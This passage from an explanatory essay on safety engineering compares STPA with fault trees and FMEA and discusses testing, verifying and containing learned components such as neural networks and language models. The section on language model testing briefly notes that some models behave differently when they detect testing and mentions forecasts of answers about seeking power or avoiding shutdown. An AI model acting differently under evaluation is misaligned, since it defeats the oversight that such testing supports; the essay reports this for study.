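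Between such changes, the railway can watch *leading indicators*, measurements that give warning before an accident. A good one for the door is the number of times the interlock blocks a command to open at speed. Suppose that 100 trains each run for 5,000 hours a year, or 500,000 hours in all. At one door opening at speed in a billion hours, the railway would expect one in 2,000 years, so a lack of accidents would be almost no evidence that the doors were meeting that rate. But if the controller gives a wrong command once in 10,000 hours, as the engineers claimed, the interlock should block about 50 a year. If the railway counts 200, the controller is giving wrong commands four times as often as claimed, and the engineers can find out why before anyone falls.

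This works only if somebody pays attention to the warning signs. One clinic's Therac-25 reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator at another clinic testified that she had stopped paying attention to such messages. Leveson wrote in 2017 that the problem is now recognising the trends that show risk is rising, rather than collecting data. The University of Chicago's Therac-20 had been blowing fuses since the university acquired it. If someone had traced the cause sooner and told AECL, the company could have looked for the same bug in the Therac-25 before the accidents in Tyler.

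## What the comparisons with older methods show

An analyst can use STPA to find the dangers of icy rails and smoke between stations, but a good engineer with an older method might find them too. STPA is worth learning only if it helps people find hazards they would otherwise miss, or find the same ones with less work. The main alternatives are fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis.

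### Fault trees and failure modes

*Fault tree analysis* (FTA) starts from one bad event and works down to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. For the train, the event could be "a door opens while the train is moving". With the interlock in place, this can happen if the controller gives a wrong command *and* the interlock fails to block it, *or* if every axle locks on ice just as the driver presses "open". The analyst splits each cause into smaller ones until they need no further explanation. If the causes are independent and rare, their probabilities multiply at an "and" and add at an "or". For the first route, multiplying gave 10^-9 an hour. If the second happens once in ten million hours, the total is

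10^-9 + 10^-7 ≈ 1.01 × 10^-7 an hour

The designers should work on the ice. But an analyst who hadn't thought of ice would have reported 10^-9, which is about 100 times too low.

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the other direction, starting from the parts. The analyst lists every component of the door system and every way it could fail, then writes down what each failure would do to the train. For example, a standstill contact that sticks open keeps the motor from opening the door in a fire, but one that sticks closed does no harm by itself. Many analysts then rank the failures. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplied the scores to get a number between 1 and 125. They note that FMEA considers only one cause of an effect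 at a time. The contact that sticks closed would therefore score low for severity, although two such failures together disable the interlock.

When smoke fills a carriage between stations, every component may be working, so an FMEA that covers only broken parts will miss the danger. An analyst who draws a fault tree for "passengers can't leave a burning train" could identify the rule that keeps the doors shut away from platforms, but must first choose that event and then be willing to record a cause that isn't a failure. Engineers have also extended FMEA to software by counting wrong behaviour as a failure even when nothing has broken. A determined analyst can therefore record almost any danger with any of these methods, which differ mainly in where they direct the analyst's attention.

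### Comparisons by Leveson's group

In 2012 Leveson's group and an engineer at Honeywell compared STPA with DO-312, a safety analysis published in 2008 by RTCA, a US standards body. DO-312 covers a new procedure for flights over oceans, where controllers have little radar coverage and so keep aircraft far apart. Crews often can't climb to a level where they would burn less fuel, because another aircraft is in the way. Under the new procedure, the crew use onboard equipment to check the other aircraft's distance and speed, then ask the controller for permission to pass through its level.

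Fleming, Spencer and colleagues (2012), in *Safety Assurance in NextGen*, objected that DO-312's fault trees assigned failure probabilities to people and software as if they were hardware. One tree attributed communication errors to corrupted data. Using STPA, the group also identified other causes, including confusion between several sources of information or between old and new radio procedures, and mistakes in speaking or copying down a message. DO-312 assumed that controllers would only very rarely approve a request without noticing that the distance was missing or too small. Fleming's group instead required the crew and controller to stay on one channel after making a request, and to have a definition of when a message is complete.

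These are sensible additions, and in *Safety Assessment of Complex, Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson, Fleming and colleagues (2012) claimed only "some additional safety requirements". But the group had studied DO-312 before doing its own analysis, so the comparison wasn't blind. It also acknowledged that no outside reviewer or expert on the procedure had checked the result. Such an expert might have pointed out that existing radio rules already covered some of the new requirements.

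A comparison is fairer if the analysts don't know about the accident they are meant to find. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, ran such a test on a nuclear plant. Leveson reports in her slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* that the test compared STPA with fault trees, FMEA and two other older methods. Two graduate students spent two weeks on it, and only STPA revealed an accident that had happened at the plant. This is good evidence that STPA can reveal what other methods miss, because hindsight couldn't have helped. But the test covered only one accident at one plant. The result would also mean less if the students listed many other scenarios, since a long enough list will include almost any accident.

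The same doubt applies to a comparison in Leveson's slides involving a recalled medical device. A team of experts spent months or years using a form of FMEA and found more than 70 possible causes of accidents. One person with moderate expertise then used STPA and found more than 175 within weeks, nine of them related to the harm that had occurred. The count doesn't show how many of the other 166 or so are real dangers and how many are harmless.

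Leveson's most striking example involves two navy escort vessels that had collided twice during tests of a system that holds a ship in position. Her group's STPA listed scenarios that the navy's fault trees and FMEA had missed, but an admiral rejected the findings. Within two months of entering service, a vessel ran into a submarine in a way that the analysis had described.

Leveson writes that all the comparisons favour STPA, and that it needed "orders of magnitude fewer resources" in those that measured effort. She and her colleagues ran many of the comparisons, so studies by other people are stronger evidence.

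The FAA sponsored a larger evaluation, but one of its two authors, John Thomas, had been Leveson's student. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe how about 20 FAA experts, and others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. The experts then compared their findings with problems that had appeared in service, which nobody had told them about beforehand. They reported finding real flaws that professional teams had overlooked, and most believed that STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice.

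The hidden problems make this a stronger test than reviewing famous accidents. But the findings come from surveys of the participants, who already knew how the 737 MAX had crashed. The FAA reissued the report in May 2025 with its findings unchanged.

### Comparisons by others

For *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students in Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. The table shows the averages over the three systems.

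| Method | Share of all the safety requirements found | Share of the types of requirement found | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

With STPA, the students found about a third more requirements than with FMEA but took about a quarter longer, so they found only slightly more per minute. STPA's advantage over fault trees was larger. It did not save these beginners "orders of magnitude" of effort, and they may have needed more time than they were allowed, since their average with STPA was only four minutes under the limit.

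The first column adds up to 100 per cent, so it shows each method's share of the combined list, not how many of the system's real dangers the students found. Trivial requirements also counted as much as vital ones. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by using Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. The experiment was also less independent than it looks, because Abdulkhaleq thanks Leveson as co-advisor in his doctoral thesis, *A System-Theoretic Safety Engineering Approach for Software-Intensive Systems* (2017).

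Sulaman and colleagues, who worked at universities in Sweden and Austria and at a consulting firm, have no such connection. They applied FMEA to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react, then compared the results with a 2014 STPA of the same system. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results, which contradicts Leveson's claim that every comparison favours STPA. But Sulaman had also led the STPA, and what he learned from it may have helped with the FMEA. The FMEA was also broad, with causes such as software defects, mismatched interfaces and missed deadlines. The study therefore suggests that a broad FMEA can come close to STPA, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary one does.

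Industry increasingly treats STPA as one method among several. VDA (2025), a volume from the German car industry's association, describes it alongside FMEA, fault trees and other techniques. This shows that engineers find STPA respectable, but not that it works better than older methods.

None of these studies measured how many accidents STPA prevents, because that would take a very large trial. Suppose that one system in 100 has a serious accident within ten years, and that STPA halves the risk. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 4,700 systems designed with STPA and 4,700 designed without it. Agreement between analysts would be much easier to measure. But in the studies by Fleming and colleagues, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, and Sulaman and colleagues, only one team applied each method to each system, so nobody can tell whether a second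 team would have found the same hazards.

### Objections to the method

The results of STPA depend heavily on who does it. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team usually needs a facilitator with years of experience on large STPA projects, and that success is limited without one. They add, correctly, that any safety analysis depends on the competence of the people doing it. But this makes the evidence harder to judge, because defenders can blame the team whenever an STPA misses a hazard. Regulators have a similar problem because, according to Thomas and Van Houdt, the FAA doesn't yet have specific enough criteria for deciding whether a company's analysts are qualified.

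There is also no proof that the list of hazards is complete. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and Thomas, goes too far in claiming that including software and human operators ensures that the analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses". An analyst can include every component of the train and still not think of ice. A better defence of STPA is that fault trees and FMEA don't guarantee completeness either.

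Engineers could at least estimate how many scenarios are missing, with the calculation biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two teams analyse the same train door separately. One finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of all the scenarios, which makes about 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are missing. This estimate will be too low if some scenarios are hard for everybody to think of, just as Knight and Leveson's programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

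The tables can also become very long. Three facts about the train gave 27 combinations for one command, and ten would give 3^10 = 59,049. Analysts can merge many of these. For example, one row can replace the nine in which the train is moving. Abdulkhaleq also developed software that generates the combinations, checks a design against the resulting constraints and produces test cases. Analysts still have to judge which combinations are dangerous, and they are more likely to make mistakes in a longer table.

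Another complaint is that STPA doesn't rank its findings or give them probabilities. A manufacturer with 175 possible causes of accidents and the money to deal with only 20 needs some way to choose. Fleming and colleagues reply that nobody can verify the probability of a misunderstood radio message, because it depends too much on the circumstances. They would rather assume that people will make the mistake and design for it.

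Leveson illustrates the difference with an airliner's wheel brakes. A conventional analysis requires that wheel braking fail completely on fewer than one flight in two million. STPA produces a scenario in which the wheels slip on a wet runway, and the automatic braking system wrongly registers that the aircraft has already slowed enough and doesn't apply the brakes. The suggested remedy is to give the system another source of information about the aircraft's speed.

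The scenario is more useful to a designer than the number, but the designer still has to decide which scenarios to address first. FMEA's scores are not a reliable guide. On Sulaman and colleagues' scale, a very unlikely failure that could cause a crash scores 5 for severity and 1 for probability, while a very likely failure with no impact scores 1 for severity and 5 for probability. If both are equally detectable, they get the same rank. It makes more sense to rank STPA's scenarios by how bad the loss would be and how cheaply a design change could prevent it. Engineers can still use fault trees for relays, contacts and other parts whose failure rates they can measure.

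### Arguing that a system is safe

Companies in Britain and some other countries often use a *safety case* to support the decision that a train is safe enough to enter service. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. For the train door, the main claim might be that it never opens while the train is moving. The supporting claims would be that the interlock blocks wrong commands and that its sensors detect when the train has stopped. The evidence would include the 216 tests of the circuit and the trials on greased track.

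The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended a similar approach for software in general. Developers should state exactly which properties a system will have, how dependable each will be, and what they assume about the system's surroundings. They should support these claims with both tests and analysis, since tests alone are usually insufficient. They could use any method they liked, but reviewing their argument for the system's dependability should cost at most about a tenth as much as constructing it.

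Jackson, whose work draws heavily on the 2007 report, illustrates the value of explicit claims with the landing of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw in 1993. To prevent pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the software allowed it only when the wheels were turning. The runway was wet, the wheels slid without turning, and the aircraft ran off the end. Jackson argues that if the requirement had been that the aircraft be on the ground, someone might have asked whether turning wheels were a reliable sign that it was.

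Leveson distrusts safety cases. In a 2011 paper on their use in certification, she warned about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People whose job is to argue that a train is safe will look for evidence that it is. She thinks they should try to show that it is unsafe, which is why STPA starts from losses.

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a good example of what worries Leveson. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

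John Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, who defend such arguments, accept that bias is a danger but think that writing the argument down makes it easier to correct, because reviewers can't challenge an assumption that nobody has stated. Their approach, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), also requires people to look for *defeaters*, specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. For the claim about the train door, a defeater would be that all the sensors may read zero on ice.

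This is a good reply, provided that somebody makes a real effort to look for defeaters. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case could have filled in a list of doubts as carelessly as they wrote the rest. STPA could help, because its scenarios are ready-made doubts to address in the safety case. The National Research Council's committee agreed with Leveson that developers can't leave the argument until the end. It wrote that building the case after finishing the software usually won't be feasible, and that the need for a convincing case should influence the choice of features, architecture and programming language.

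The committee wanted the evidence to include an estimate of how likely operators are to behave as the design requires, but Fleming and colleagues in Leveson's group say that no one can verify such an estimate.

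## How the limits of testing change when behaviour is learned

Programmers wrote every rule in the train's door controller, so an engineer can read and question them. A *learned system* has at least one component whose behaviour comes from data. Suppose the railway replaces the light beam across the doorway with a camera and a *neural network*, a program that turns the numbers in an image into a score for "clear" or "blocked". The network consists of many simple units called *neurons*. A typical neuron multiplies each input by a number called a *weight* and adds up the results. It passes on the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

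A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It runs the network on thousands of photographs that people have labelled "clear" or "blocked", and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the scores mostly match the labels.

### Counting the inputs again

Many image networks take colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a picture has 150,528 values. Each value can be any of 256 levels, so there are 256^150,528 possible pictures, or about 10^362,507. A language model is a network that writes text in reply to a *prompt*. It reads the prompt as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

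When behaviour is learned, testers can no longer sort the inputs into sensible groups. This is a bigger problem than the number of inputs, which makes little practical difference because nobody could finish testing a 64-bit multiplier either. If the doors must stay locked above 5 km/h, a tester can try 5 and 6, on either side of the limit. But nearly all of the 10^362,507 pictures are coloured noise that no camera would produce, and nobody can write down the boundary of the set that matters, such as pictures of a child's hand in a doorway.

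An image network usually keeps no memory from one picture to the next, so the possible cases are easier to count because testers don't have to consider long histories of inputs. But most language models pick each token partly at random, so testers need to try each prompt more than once, since it can produce a harmless answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next.

### Coverage without branches

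The code that runs a neural network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and it does much the same work for every picture, so running it on a single picture may execute every statement. The network's output for a given picture depends on its weights, which coverage tools treat as data.

In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test switches on. Their tool, DeepXplore, altered images to raise this share and to make several networks give different answers. When the answers differed, at least one network was wrong, so nobody had to label the altered images. The tool found thousands of mistakes. It would miss any mistake that all the networks shared, a weakness Knight and Leveson also found in separately written programs.

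A tiny network shows what neuron coverage can miss. Suppose that x is the position of a passenger's hand in the doorway, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The network has two neurons and adds up their results:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The network reports "blocked" if its output is above 0.5. A tester puts a hand at the right edge, which switches on the first neuron, and then at the left edge, which switches on the second. The output is 1 both times, so both tests pass, and neuron coverage is 100 per cent because the tests have switched on both neurons. But when the hand is in the middle, the output is 0, and the door closes on it.

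The larger a neural network is, the more combinations of active neurons testing leaves untried. A network with 300 neurons could have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, yet a few pictures may switch on every neuron at least once. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test images designed to increase neuron coverage, the share of neurons switched on by at least one test. They found that raising coverage exposed fewer defects and made the images less natural, and they doubted that it was a meaningful goal.

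Other researchers have proposed finer measures, but these share the problem that a neuron isn't tied to any of the railway's requirements. In ordinary code, a programmer usually adds a branch because a requirement calls for it, so an untested branch often points to an untested requirement.

### Small changes with large effects

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make image networks misclassify pictures by changing them too slightly for people to notice. These altered pictures are called *adversarial examples*. In a well-known case from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a network identified a photograph as a panda with 58 per cent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence after an invisible change.

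Strictly speaking, a network's scores change continuously with its inputs, as the bending of a steel beam does with its load. But the scores can change very steeply, and the final answer jumps when one score overtakes another. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the steepness by the number of inputs. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves each value by one brightness level, or 1/255, in the direction that raises the score, the total change is

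150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.015. A tester could therefore try thousands of random small changes, see the score hardly move, and wrongly conclude that no small change can matter.

The same arithmetic suggests that adversarial examples of this kind will almost never arise by chance, so they matter most where someone might attack the system. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on a stop sign, and in laboratory tests a network read it as a speed limit sign in every picture. A railway may have few attackers, but glare, fog and dirty lenses will alter its cameras' pictures by far more than one brightness level. A correct answer on a clean picture doesn't firmly limit what the network might do in those conditions.

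### Training data in place of requirements

Leveson's objection to testing is that the requirements may be wrong, but a learned component may have no written requirements at all. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, discusses this problem. In traditional design, each component has a written specification, but the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples.

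Jaffe defines requirements as complete only if every program that satisfies them is one that people want. Labelled photographs are far from complete requirements, because two networks can match every label and still give different answers for a doorway with a guide dog in it. Training produces one of these networks without anyone having decided what the answer for that doorway should be.

The network may also rely on a pattern that the people who collected the pictures never noticed. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others. They often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that hadn't supplied training data. The National Academies committee wants testers to check for such accidental patterns, and acknowledges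 that this will need better test data and better ways to explain what a network has learned.

Developers usually set aside some of the labelled pictures before training and measure the network's accuracy on those. This exposes a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, but it doesn't reveal gaps in the training pictures, because the test set has the same gaps. If nobody photographed a wheelchair in a doorway, neither set contains one, and the measured accuracy stays high. The labels serve as the oracle, and people make mistakes in them. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6 per cent of the labels were wrong in a standard set of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to compare image networks.

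Even with perfect labels, training would still give rare cases too little weight, because it normally aims to reduce the average error. Suppose one picture in 100,000 shows a scarf caught in the door. A network that gets every such picture wrong loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. The committee found that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because their statistical assumptions "discount rare events".

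Engineers can still write requirements for the whole system. For example, the safety constraint "The door must not close on a person" is the same whether the sensor is a light beam or a camera. But nobody can translate it into a rule about pixels. Under Leveson's narrow definition of failure, a network with no requirements can't fail, even if the door closes on someone, so the hazard is a more useful starting point than the failure.

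The car industry has reached a similar position in its standard ISO 21448, which, as the National Academies committee describes it, deals with the risks that arise when a system works as intended but meets situations beyond its abilities. Developers of language models do publish descriptions of the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Testers can compare answers with these documents, but two careful readers may disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

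### What 10,000 safe answers prove

Statistical testing doesn't require anyone to understand how a program works, so the 3/t bound applies to learned systems too. Suppose a language model answers 10,000 randomly chosen prompts without giving dangerous instructions. With 95 per cent confidence, the rate of dangerous answers is below 3 in 10,000. If people send the model a billion requests a day, that bound still allows up to 300,000 dangerous answers a day. To show that the average was below one a day, testers would need three billion safe answers, and a person or a program would have to judge each one.

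Language models do make some of the conditions for this calculation easier to meet. Testers can start each conversation from the same state, as Ladkin recommended for ordinary programs, and can run thousands of copies at once. But the test prompts must also resemble the ones people will send, and those change as users find new uses for the model and attackers look for weak points. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

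Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a fix for one kind of mistake may change the outputs for unrelated inputs. Failure-free tests run before retraining therefore no longer support any firm upper limit on the failure rate.

### Forecasting rare answers

Testers can learn more from a passed test if they measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this by estimating each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses in a test may still produce dangerous instructions once in a million attempts. If people send a million such prompts, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63 per cent.

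The method looks at the riskiest prompts in a small test and extrapolates to a larger number. Suppose the riskiest 1 per cent of prompts have elicitation probabilities above 10^-8, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent have probabilities above 10^-4. Making the group ten times smaller has halved the exponent. If that pattern continues, the thresholds for the next groups are:

| Riskiest share of prompts | Elicitation probability above |
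|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^-8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^-2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^-1 |

A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no dangerous answer. But among 100,000 prompts, testers should expect about one that draws a dangerous answer at least a tenth of the time. The logarithm of that threshold, here a tenth, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues justify this with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and estimate the factor from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

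The researchers tried the method on four models from the AI company Anthropic, where most of them worked, using prompts that asked about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

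Most of these experiments measured the probability of one sentence, which takes little compute but misses dangerous answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. They predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time, and were right in 75 per cent of cases. They also forecast how different instructions from developers would affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their predicted probabilities were off by only 0.05 on average, but a model's choice between two options may be a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

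This improves on counting passes and failures, because elicitation probabilities can give warning of a failure, as a bending beam does. But the forecast depends on the pattern continuing, much as Butler and Finelli's straight line depended on each fix helping as much as the last. Jones and colleagues checked the forecast over at most three orders of magnitude, and they used the same kinds of prompts for the test and the forecast. Forecasting from 10,000 test prompts to a billion requests spans five orders of magnitude, and attackers change their prompts.

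### Driving miles

Self-driving cars are the largest public test of the 3/t bound for systems with learned components. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

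This looked impractical in 2016, but fleets have since grown. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. It reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In an earlier journal article covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers put the reduction at 85 per cent.

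These figures are strong evidence about injuries, which are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers. A fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher. Waymo's cars have been in crashes that caused injuries, but they have driven far enough to show a large difference from human drivers. The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison, and Waymo's own staff chose them, but a bias in that choice would have to be very large to explain a difference of 85 or 90 per cent.

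The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Even 127 million miles without a death would only rule out rates above 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate in the RAND calculation. Two crashes involving Waymo cars during that time were fatal, although in both another vehicle ran into the Waymo. The record also combines many software versions and comes from particular cities with little snow.

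Averages over miles can hide a problem that affects every car at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Some Waymo cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on, and the company halted its service for the day. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, adds that the sudden, widespread stoppages seem to have overwhelmed the staff who help the cars remotely. Millions of miles with working traffic lights were poor evidence about this situation, because the cars didn't encounter it independently.

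Crash figures also leave out hazards that cause no loss. In the same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had sometimes driven past stopped school buses. If no child is crossing, such a mistake does not add to the crash count. To find it, someone has to count dangerous manoeuvres as well as collisions, just as the railway can count the commands its interlock blocks.

### How to prove something about a network

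Formal verification can cover every input within a stated range, and researchers have extended it to neural networks. The network with two neurons is small enough to show how. Suppose other software treats any output above 1.5 as a sign of a broken camera, so engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

1. The position x is between −1 and 1, so each neuron's result is between 0 and 1.
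2. Adding these ranges gives an output between 0 and 2, which isn't enough for a proof.
3. The verifier splits the problem into two halves, with x below zero and x above zero.
4. In each half one neuron is always at zero, so the output is at most 1, and the proof is complete.

This method is called *branch and bound*. If the engineers instead check whether the output is always above 0.5, the search ends with a counterexample, such as x = 0, where the hand is in the middle of the doorway. A network with 300 neurons could need up to 2^300 such splits. Good verifiers avoid most of them by calculating tighter ranges.

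The most studied example is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One property to be checked is that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Engineers can state this property clearly because the inputs are physical quantities. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) recount in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that early attempts to check such properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each check.

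Image networks need a different kind of property, because nobody can define a hand in pixels. The usual one is *local robustness*, which means that no small change to a particular picture alters the answer. If a picture has 3,072 values and each may move up or down by one brightness level, a single proof covers up to 3^3,072 pictures, or about 10^1,465, which is far more than anyone could test. But all of those pictures look the same to a person, and the proof doesn't apply to a photograph of the same hand in a glove.

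Researchers have tried using a second network to describe more varied pictures. In one of the competition's tasks, a generator draws a road scene from five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle ahead. The verifier checks whether another network estimates roughly the right distance for every scene in a small range. This is closer to what a driver needs, but the proof covers only the scenes the generator can draw.

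### Results in 2025 and 2026

The yearly competition shows what these methods can now do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest. The winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It also won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 questions from a smaller set.

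The 94 per cent isn't the chance that an engineer's own question will get an answer, because the people who propose the questions select them, sometimes leaving out the easiest and sometimes shrinking the networks to make a proof feasible. Nearly a third of the questions in 2026 concerned networks with only about 4,000 weights. These networks check whether a sentence belongs to a safety-related category, such as someone asking if they are talking to a robot. A much larger model first turns the sentence into numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

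The networks in the competition range from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest is VGGNet16, an image network. The competition includes 18 questions about it, some of which allow only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have fewer than 80,000 weights each. Their designers made them unusually small because this design is hard to verify, and they classify only about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. A language model with 100 billion weights would be more than 700 times the size of VGGNet16, and verifying it would also require a precise definition of a harmful answer.

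Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the 2026 competition sorts small pictures into ten classes and gets 83.5 per cent right. For 66 per cent of pictures, the verifier could prove that the answer was right and would stay so if each pixel value changed by up to two brightness levels. When the training aimed at changes of up to eight levels, these figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary networks get well over 95 per cent of the same pictures right, but without such proofs. A railway would have to choose between more mistakes on normal pictures and less certainty about slightly altered ones.

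The verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, one tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, mostly because of a late programming error. Another gave 94, and the winner gave one. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that a second program, such as a proof assistant, could check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Such proofs would be particularly useful now that AI can write verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University used the AI programming tool Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second, settling 3,108 questions.

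Rounding can also make a proof fail to hold on a real computer. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, and different processors may round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. The differences are tiny, so they matter only when a score is very close to the limit, where a wrong proof would also be hardest to notice.

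Proof is therefore most useful for small networks that control something using a few measurements. Engineers can state what those networks must do, and verifiers can often determine whether they do it. For a camera in a doorway, a proof can rule out some kinds of tampering, but engineers still have to test whether the network recognises a hand.

### From 97 per cent to one in a billion

The National Academies committee illustrates the remaining gap with two figures: 97.0 per cent accuracy for the best image network on ImageNet, and an error rate of 10^-9 as a common requirement for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough. The first figure comes from a 2019 network and counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. With one guess, that network scored about 84 per cent. Newer networks do better, but even one error in 1,000 pictures would be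 a million times the required rate.

The two rates may not be directly comparable, because one is per picture and aviation's target is per hour. At ten pictures a second, a network that misreads 3 per cent of them makes 1,080 mistakes an hour. Most would do no harm, because the door isn't closing or nobody is in the way. Waiting for the same reading from several pictures helps, but less than multiplying the error rates suggests, because consecutive pictures look almost the same and a network that misreads one will probably misread the next.

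According to the National Academies committee, existing machine-learning methods can't close this gap alone. In its view, part of the problem is that machine-learning researchers have mostly tried to improve the average score of single components, while safety engineers expect a specification, a traceable cause for each error and an analysis of the whole system. The committee wants research on networks that stay accurate throughout the conditions they are meant for, and more work on verification, including approaches that don't depend on scaling up today's methods.

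Carchidi goes further and doubts that machine learning alone can meet the standard. He asks the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on systems that combine learned components with explicit rules. Engineers could read the rules, test them and sometimes prove properties of them, but the learned part would still have no complete specification.

The committee accepts that learned components will never be perfect, and concludes that engineers have to design systems that are safer than those components. It assessed the field as of the end of 2024, and networks have improved a great deal since. Better accuracy means fewer mistakes, but it doesn't provide the missing requirements or shorten the test needed to show that a mistake happens less than once in a billion hours.

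## How far system design can contain a learned component

In 2023 Leveson and John Thomas published a list of open questions about safety-critical software, including how to assure that AI software implements its safety requirements. For most learned components, nobody can yet do this directly. But engineers can sometimes assign the requirement to another part of the system, such as an interlock that keeps a train door shut at speed. They then have to show only that this other part works whatever the learned component does.

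### A learned driver and a simple checker

Suppose a railway uses a neural network to drive its trains because the network stops them more precisely and uses less electricity than human drivers. Once a second, the network sets how hard the train accelerates or brakes. The hazard is a train passing a red signal. The engineers put a *runtime checker*, a small program that compares every command with a rule, between the network and the motors. If a command breaks the rule, a *backup controller* takes over, which in this case only has to apply the emergency brake.

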